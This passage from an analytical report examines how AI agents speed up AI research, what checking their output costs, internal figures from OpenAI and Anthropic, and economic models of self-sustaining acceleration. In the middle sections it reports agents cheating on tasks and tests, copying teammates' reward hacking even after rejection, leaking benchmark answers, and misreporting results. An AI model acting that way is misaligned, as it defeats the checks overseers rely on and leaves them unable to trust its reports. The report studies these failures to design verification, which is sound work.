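Reading the code was much more informative. During a pause in reviewing, the editor read the code behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. Another agent then audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

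A guest editor went further and turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into scripts that ran on the original data:

| Reviewer's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Half of the major objections did not overturn the paper's main conclusion, and a fifth of the minor ones did, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide until someone tests them. These figures are shares of objections, not failure rates for papers, since one paper can attract several.

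Interpretation was the agents' weakest skill. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries, and one plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in self-improvement. Checking that a paper matches its output files wouldn't reveal either mistake.

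The study compared 125 papers written by agents on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills) with 166 conference papers written by people. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of the human papers. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 11% of the agents' papers and 76% of the human papers.

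Selection explains some of this gap, because the human papers had all passed review at major conferences. In a comparison with 202 human preprints, which hadn't necessarily passed any review, the human lead in novelty was only 0.39 points out of 10. But those scores came from two AI models that saw only the text, a method the same study found unreliable.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure to replicate results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. A good checking procedure may therefore matter more than the number of agents.

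The agents' findings also showed little sign of compounding. Chains of papers citing earlier papers did not exceed the length expected by chance. When agents could see one another's scores, they converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

### How much checking each model needs

Some models need much closer supervision than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which means satisfying the test without doing the work as intended. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, so rates vary widely even within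 one company.

If these rates applied to the earlier example of a loop with 700 runs and 21 real improvements, and every cheat produced a better score, GPT-6.2 Astra would add about 6 false hits and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 440. Actual rates in a research loop could be much higher or lower, because they depend on how easy the scorer is to fool. Still, a cheap model can cost more than it saves if each false hit takes half an hour of a person's time.

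Checks are still needed when the average is low. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability tests, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. When agents work in teams, rejecting a bad result may not be enough. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents often copied a teammate's cheating even when they could see that a reviewer had rejected it. A shared record of earlier trials usually helps a search, but it may be safer to leave rejected cheats out of it.

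### What the practical checks cost

Five checks cover most of the ways a gain can be false. The table gives their costs for a loop that has kept 20 changes, assuming $3 per GPU-hour as before. It also assumes that each version is run eight times and that the larger model needs ten times as much computing.

| Check | What it catches | Cost with five-minute runs | Cost with 1,000-GPU-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
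| Rerun the old and new versions on fresh seeds | Lucky runs | $4 | $48,000 |
| Score both on untouched test data | Changes that only suit the validation data | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Remove one change at a time | Changes that contribute nothing | $40 | $480,000 |
| Repeat the comparison on a larger model | Gains that don't transfer | $40 | $480,000 |
| Have a second agent read and rerun the code | Bugs, cheating and misreported results | $0.75 | About $3,000 |

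All five checks together need about as much computing as 340 ordinary runs, or roughly half of a 700-run search. With five-minute runs that costs about $85, so a team has little excuse for skipping any of them. With the long runs it costs about $1 million, and a team would have to choose. It could start with the test data and the second agent, which are the cheapest, and remove changes in groups before testing them one by one.

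Each check can miss real improvements. Eight runs of each version reliably detect only gains of about 1.4 times the noise or more, so many small but real improvements would look useless. Removing one change at a time can mislead when two changes fix the same weakness, because removing either one makes no difference while the other is still in place, even though removing both would hurt performance.

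Test data costs almost nothing to use, but each time an agent sees a score and responds to it, the data becomes more like validation data and less reliable as a check. This happened in the weak-to-strong project. Someone therefore has to set the test data aside before the search begins and keep the agents away from it.

The second agent should start fresh and work from the files, because an author's write-up may leave out the most important fact, as Sol's did in InnovationEval. Using a different model also helps, because many of the 936 agents ran on the same few model families and had the same blind spots.

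### Whether checking can be as cheap as generating

When a script scores each change an agent makes, it discards the failures automatically, so only the few changes it keeps need more tests. A system that writes papers can turn every attempt, including the failures, into a claim that needs checking. If two people each spent an hour on every one of ResearchArena's 117 papers, at $100 an hour, checking would cost $23,400, more than 20 times as much as generating them.

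AI reviewers that read only the text are far cheaper, but they filter out very little. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written research. Half the cases were flawed, so guessing would score 50%. The auditors were right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% of the time when they also had the code and other working files.

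Suppose that 10 of 100 papers are free of such flaws, and that the auditors make both kinds of mistake equally often:

| Audit | Sound papers that pass | Flawed papers that pass | Share of passing papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5 | 42 | 11% |
| Text and files | 8 | 17 | 33% |
| Two independent audits with files | 7 | 3 | 68% |

A text-only audit is almost worthless here, even if it costs little. Two audits with access to the files turn a mostly unsound collection into a mostly sound one, but only if the audits make independent mistakes, which is unlikely when the same model does both. Authors can also learn to write papers that appeal to the reviewer. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites another study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of deliberately fabricated papers in some settings.

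Inspecting the files can still take much less compute than doing the research, because an agent can read code and recompute figures from saved outputs without training anything. Rerunning an experiment takes about as much compute as the original run, but is needed only when the saved outputs are in doubt. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that researchers publish the code, the raw outputs and a record of failed attempts in a form that agents can use. Machines would then do the objective checks, and people would judge novelty and significance.

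That human part of checking is harder to reduce. A computer can verify a proof written in Lean, but none of the three mathematics papers that OpenAI withdrew had one. No program can verify that a result is important or that an experiment answers the question. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had groups of agents work on optimisation theory and physical science with no scientific ideas from people. A fresh agent reviewed every result, but within weeks the agents had still produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in that time. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in what they have checked, but they don't yet know how much of the rest is correct or new.

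Checking AI's output can take less time than AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The other 54% spent a quarter or less, although some of them may be checking too little.

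## Figures from inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both use agents throughout their research departments, and both published figures on this use in 2026. Some measure inputs, such as how long the agents run, and others measure activity, such as how much code a person produces. Very few measure whether the models got better. None gives a company-wide hit rate, meaning the share of experiments that improved a released model.

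| Company and date (2026) | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Share of research compute spent on internal coding inference up 100-fold in six months | Input |
| OpenAI, August | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Input |
| OpenAI, August | More than $600 of agent use a day by the median researcher | Input |
| OpenAI, August | Record number of experiments per experimenter | Activity |
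| OpenAI, October | Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help | Activity |
| Anthropic, March | Fourfold output, by the staff's own estimate | Activity |
| Anthropic, April | Next step better than the researcher's in 64% of 129 selected cases | Progress in one skill |
| Anthropic, second quarter | Eight times as much merged code per engineer | Activity |
| Anthropic, August | Claude leads 26% of research and development work | Activity |
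| Anthropic, October | Capability index rising 1.9 times as fast as before (METR's estimate) | Progress |

### Running time, spending and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, summed across all the agents working at once, for every eight hours a person works. An hour an agent spends on a dead end counts the same as an hour it spends fixing a serious bug. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) nevertheless describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day.

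In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October the median had reached $2,400 and running time had risen to 5.7 agent-workdays. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a researcher's own day costs $800, so the median researcher's agents cost three times as much as the researcher at list prices, though OpenAI presumably pays less than that.

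The fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Running time didn't quite double over the same period. Either typical researchers are catching up with the heavy users or an hour of agent time has become more expensive, and neither would mean that the results are better.

In July, OpenAI had also said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and the size of the increase partly reflects how little OpenAI used agents then. Unless total compute grows, using more of it to run agents leaves less for experiments.

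The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run, and over the next week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips. If a shortage of chips was already limiting experiments, adding chips would raise the number of experiments whether or not agents helped.

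There is better evidence that agents have removed some everyday delays. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions to one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. These are still measures of activity, but researchers who used to wait for help can presumably now get back to work sooner.

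### How often delegated tasks succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. However, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The company's November figures, as The Rundown AI reports them, count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

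| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed what they delegated over this period, so the improvement may come partly from better choices of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding (work on the software that runs trained models). In a workload made up of only these two kinds of task, raising the share of checks from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The models improved between March and October, so the change of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the published rates don't show how much each cause contributed.

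OpenAI's September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended research is the hardest kind of work to score, and agents did badly on it in the shadow evaluations, so leaving it out probably inflates the success rates. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents completed 35% of tasks of less than a day without help, so they still depend heavily on human direction.

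OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of task to see what researchers delegate, using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output, but that share is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because deciding which experiment to run takes far fewer words than writing the code for it.

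In interviews, OpenAI researchers told the company that agents had poor research judgement. The company sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is the closest OpenAI's data come to showing that agents' ideas improved a released model, but it relies on researchers' memories and leaves out how many of the agents' other ideas failed.

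### Anthropic's code, polls and judges

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

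Thomas Kwa of METR started a discussion on the forum LessWrong about what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. One example from the discussion assumes that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and that each used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could do only twice as much of the other work, so the amount of useful code could only double. An eightfold increase would be possible only if the other work had taken no more than an eighth of the time. If it took more, either agents have sped up the other work too, or much of the new code is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

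Anthropic gives an example of the second possibility. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the company can't have thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting the fixes as four years of output therefore exaggerates the gain, though they are useful.

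One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones "about as often as before". This could mean as often per idea tested, in which case the team now finds more good ideas, or as often per month, in which case the additional tests have not led to more good ideas. Counts of experiments or lines of code would be the same in both cases.

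In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

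In a survey of OpenAI staff, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. On the simplest reading, 60% of the team with agents would match the whole team without them, which implies that agents multiply output by about 1.7. The estimate of 4 came from a different company and a different question, but the gap between the two is still a good reason not to rely on either number.

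A Claude judge rated 76% of the most open-ended Claude Code sessions as successful in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Some of these successes may be wrong results, because a researcher who doesn't notice a mistake won't correct it.

Anthropic checked the judge that preferred Mythos Preview's next step in 64% of the cases where the researcher had gone astray. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the same kind of judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it wasn't simply favouring AI. At these rates, a model would match the researcher overall only if the researcher had gone astray in about 68% of decisions. Many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the two sets can't give an average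 for a normal working day.

A newer Anthropic measure is meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights each task by the human working time it takes and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude's share took no time and nothing else got faster, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog considers measures of this type close to useless, because they don't account for how AI changes which work a company does.

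### The one estimate of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the figure that comes closest to measuring AI R&D acceleration directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. The figure is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

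Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gives 1.4. That figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, where agents have improved most.

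METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But nobody ran a comparison without agents, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

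The multiples for Anthropic are smaller for measures closer to progress: eight for code, four for people's estimates of their own output, and about two for the capability index. The three cover different periods and groups of staff, so the exact ratios between them mean little. But we would expect this order if much of the extra code and output did not contribute to better models.

Small differences in these estimates can matter for safety. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

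### Whether incremental progress can be automated

Anthropic argues that AI research can speed up greatly even if agents never learn to choose good directions. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this work. If Claude does all of it and people concentrate on setting directions, which is a few per cent of the work, each person can steer much more research.

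The nanoGPT speedrun supports the first step of this argument, since 77 mostly modest records together made training 31 times faster. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits come at large scale, which counts against that step. Rare ideas can take little of a company's working time and still produce much of its progress. Anthropic's evidence that Claude can do the incremental work also comes largely from tasks with a clear score, such as its code-speed test.

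Even if most of the work is automatable, the rest limits the overall speed. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If agents make a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast:

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Overall speed if that share goes 10 times as fast | Overall speed if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
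| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Anthropic accepts that automating some tasks moves the bottleneck to others, and has already seen this happen. As agents wrote more code, human code review became a bottleneck, and employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

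The disagreement is therefore about how large the remaining share is and whether agents will take it over too. If setting directions is 5% of the work, automating the rest could make research at most 20 times faster. But that share covers only human effort. If half of the time between an idea and a result is spent waiting for experiments to run, agents that did everything else instantly would only double the speed.

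Companies can also automate a bottleneck once they notice it. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that there are no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

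However, a bottleneck can be hard to notice at today's speeds. Suppose agents can't speed up 10% of the work. If they do the other 90% twice as fast, the whole becomes 1.8 times as fast, and hardly anyone would notice the shortfall. But even doing that 90% 100 times as fast would make the whole only about 9 times as fast. The absence of an obvious bottleneck at a twofold speed-up is therefore weak evidence that there would be none at a tenfold one.

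Anthropic says that even its conservative case implies "compounding acceleration", but the argument so far supports only a one-time increase in research speed from handing a fixed share of the work to agents. For the speed to keep rising, agents would have to take over more of the work or get faster at it, or each discovery would have to make the next one easier.

### What companies could publish

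Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Running time, spending and lines of code are easy to measure because software logs them automatically. These figures would settle more:

- the number of improvements adopted in released models per unit of experiment compute, quarter by quarter
- the number of experiments behind those improvements, including failures, and whether a person or an agent proposed each one
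- the average gain from an adopted improvement, measured again at the size of the released model
- the share of gains on small models that also appeared on large ones
- success rates on a fixed set of research tasks, with people checking a random sample of the AI judge's verdicts
- the hours people spend correcting and reviewing agents' work
- results from a trial that gives the newest agents to some research teams, chosen at random, and not to others

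An invented example shows why the first of these matters most:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in a quarter | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Experiment compute (GPU-hours) | 1 million | 2 million |
| Improvements adopted | 30 | 45 |
| Hit rate | 3% | 1.5% |
| Improvements per million GPU-hours | 30 | 22.5 |

This company could truthfully announce that its researchers run three times as many experiments, but it would be making only 50% more improvements, and a quarter fewer per unit of compute. Improvements may have become harder to find, and the ratio might have fallen further without agents, so the drop wouldn't prove that the agents were wasting compute. Only the randomised trial could show how much the agents contributed.

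Companies have commercial reasons to keep such data private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could still publish improvements per unit of compute as an index, set to 100 in the first quarter. Outsiders would see the trend without learning the company's methods or how much compute it has. OpenAI already favours requiring companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself, and such an index could easily be part of that requirement.

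## Economic models of whether research gains feed on themselves

In two days, Karpathy's agent cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, which makes training 1.12 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.12-fold speed-up takes about six weeks.

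The 700-fold figure doesn't include better chips. METR attributes an estimate of 707-fold to Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, and describes it as a speed-up on fixed hardware. It does include software that gets more work out of the same chip, such as lower-precision arithmetic. The nanochat record also counts hours on a fixed set of chips, so the comparison is reasonable. Other measures of progress since GPT-2 give longer times:

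| What fell between 2019 and 2026 | Total | Per year | Time to gain 1.12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time on the same chips | 707-fold | 2.5-fold | 6 weeks |
| Cost in dollars, including cheaper chips | 600-fold | 2.5-fold | 7 weeks |
| Calculations needed, counting better use of data | About 300-fold | 2.2-fold | 8 weeks |
| Cost, by a rival estimate that METR cites | About 75-fold | 1.9-fold | 10 weeks |
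| Calculations needed, with the data held fixed | About 30-fold | 1.6-fold | 13 weeks |

The second row is Karpathy's figure, which Willison (2026) reports. The third and fifth rows come from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which also estimates that the price of a calculation fell about tenfold from 2019 to 2024. Karpathy's figure is slightly smaller than the 707-fold figure, although it should be far larger because it includes that fall in price. The two figures use different tests of what counts as matching GPT-2, and details of the original 2019 training are uncertain. The agent's two days were therefore worth between six weeks and three months of average progress.

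That pace can't continue, because if the agent sped up training 1.12-fold every two days, training would be more than a billion times as fast after a year. The second round of the search sped it up only 1.09-fold. The nanochat code was also new and easy to improve. In the five weeks before the agent's record, people had made it 1.5 times as fast, a gain that takes about five months at the average rate of progress on the same measure.

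### Agents clear the easy ideas first

A harder test starts from code that people have already improved for a long time. METR (2026) started agents from the 78th record in the nanoGPT speedrun and compared their gains with what people would have achieved for the same money. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which agents and people achieve equal gains. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

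METR spent more than $10,000 on the agents and estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,000. A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.2%, or five days of average progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the code, but their gains vanished when METR re-tested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, which then levelled off. Most of the cost came from running experiments. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, but a cheaper one would probably not have raised the level at which the gains stopped.

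Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is a cheap robot that picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let *h* and *a* be the effort of people and agents, each measured as money spent times the rate at which a dollar finds apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then

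λe^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − λ)e^(−*h*)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the improvements and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With an invented rate for people, the model gives:

| Money spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
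| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is $3,400. Spending another $3,400 on the agent would find only 1% more of the improvements, so a second agent can't replace a second person. The best plan is to switch to people after spending $1,350 on the agent, when another dollar spent on either would find equally many improvements. By then the agent has found 22% of the improvements. Finding as many with people would have cost about $2,500, so the agent saves roughly $1,160. The saving happens once, because people afterwards make progress at the same proportional rate as before. A better model with a longer reach brings another one-time saving.

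The model leaves out some ways in which agents could do better. It assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy ideas for agents, although Prime Intellect's agents started making progress again when they received new human records. It also covers only agents working alone, not agents helping people. The calibration is imprecise too, because Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what agents could add to a well-tuned algorithm in March 2026, equivalent to about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

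If agents work on AI itself, the ideas they find can make the next agents more capable. Cunningham and Shetty show that agents can then sustain progress without people only if enough ideas lie just beyond their current ability. Each gain in ability has to bring enough new ideas within reach to produce another gain at least as large. If there are no ideas at the next level of difficulty, agents stop making progress until people find harder ones.

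### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Nobody can count the ideas that remain, so economists use a model with quantities that are easier to estimate. It starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Let *R* be research effort, which combines researchers, experiments and AI agents. In a simple form, the equation is

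improvement in *A* per year = *R*^*p* × *A*^(1 − *b*)

The exponent *p* measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and *b* measures how much harder improvements become to find as *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *R*^*p* × *A*^(−*b*). If *b* is positive, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising, as studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found.

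When research effort *R* and efficiency *A* both grow at steady rates, the exponent *p* times the growth rate of *R* must equal the exponent *b* times the growth rate of *A*. The ratio *p*/*b*, called the return to research, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives an estimate of this ratio.

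To add AI, Cunningham and colleagues connect efficiency back to research through two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input.

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. A 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by *s*%.
2. More capable models do more research. A 1% rise in capability raises research effort by *q*%.
3. More research finds better algorithms. A 1% rise in research effort eventually raises efficiency by *p*/*b*%.

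A 1% improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of (*p*/*b*) × *q* × *s* per cent. If that product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. The equation gives the same condition. Research effort now rises with *A*^(*qs*), so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*pqs* − *b*), which increases with *A* only if *pqs* is greater than *b*. If it is, growth accelerates without extra people or compute.

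A product below 1 can still speed up progress substantially. If the number of researchers grows steadily and the product is *k*, the equation implies that efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − *k*) times as fast as it would without feedback. For a product of 0.6, that is 2.5 times as fast. But if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing, so that AI is the only source of extra research effort, progress gradually slows.

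Cunningham and colleagues also consider a financial feedback loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. This could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop is too weak to do so. But it is a different claim from research gains feeding on themselves, because it depends on adding compute.

### What current figures imply

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used to estimate acceleration at Anthropic. They put it on an exponential scale, so each extra point is the same proportional gain. Across many models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points. This makes *s* about 6.5, so gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency.

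To calculate the return to research, the model uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and chips at AI companies have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. A capability point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

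The actual effect seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and in the survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point, and 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 is about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

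All three inputs are uncertain, and changing only one of them can reverse the conclusion:

| Assumption changed | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.2 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Staff became 1.7 times as productive, not 4 times | 0.2 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human labour, a third of research effort | 0.2 |
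| Half of the effect of better algorithms appears only in larger training runs | 0.3 |

The return to research depends on how fast efficiency and research effort grow, and companies publish neither rate. The threefold figure for efficiency covers only pretraining. Estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found lower rates for pretraining, 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. If the coding inference that OpenAI has expanded quickly is already a sizeable part of research spending, the return is below 1.

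The research gain from a capability point is the least certain input. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and the survey of OpenAI staff implied a factor of only 1.7. Both are estimates of what people produce, and human labour is only part of research effort. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with the benchmark score of another. Early coding agents probably added little, so the average of 9% over 16 points could hide a recent rise to above 15%.

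The research gain per point can also be estimated from a company's budget. If the company divides its budget sensibly, the gain should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, multiplied by a number for how well a smarter model substitutes for more copies. Work from 2023 implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3, so a company would need to spend between half and all of its research budget on running models to reach the 15% threshold. No company has published that share, and the 2023 figures may not apply to today's agents, but this method also suggests that the loop was well short of the threshold.

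The value of *s* has the most data behind it, but the data measure the effect of more training compute. Applying them to algorithms assumes that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute does. If many of the best algorithms help only in larger training runs, discovering them with a fixed amount of compute would raise capability by less. Researchers might then look for algorithms suited to smaller runs, which they have had little reason to do while compute was growing.

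We can't tell from the speed of AI progress whether the product has passed 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derives a similar threshold and shows that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for crossing it. More staff and chips can make progress fast while feedback remains weak, so METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't establish whether the threshold has been crossed. And just above the threshold, the feedback may be too weak to notice. In Burtsev's model, which defines the ratio slightly differently, a ratio of 1.2 means a small lead grows by at most 20% with each generation of models, however fast the research goes.

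Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold when none of them would alone. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own discoveries and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Together they have a ratio of 1.1. An estimate based on data from a single company could therefore be too low for the industry as a whole.

### Why an acceleration might be temporary

The elasticities can change as AI improves, so crossing the threshold once doesn't guarantee that acceleration continues. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Their main example is a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI helps to improve.

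Suppose that training a model takes 50 hours for each process. Suppose also that the feedback would have a strength of 3 if the process AI can improve took up all the time. Its actual strength is 3 times that process's share of the total:

| Speed of the process AI improves | Total time | Overall speed | Its share of the time | Strength of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 hours | 1 times | 50% | 1.5 |
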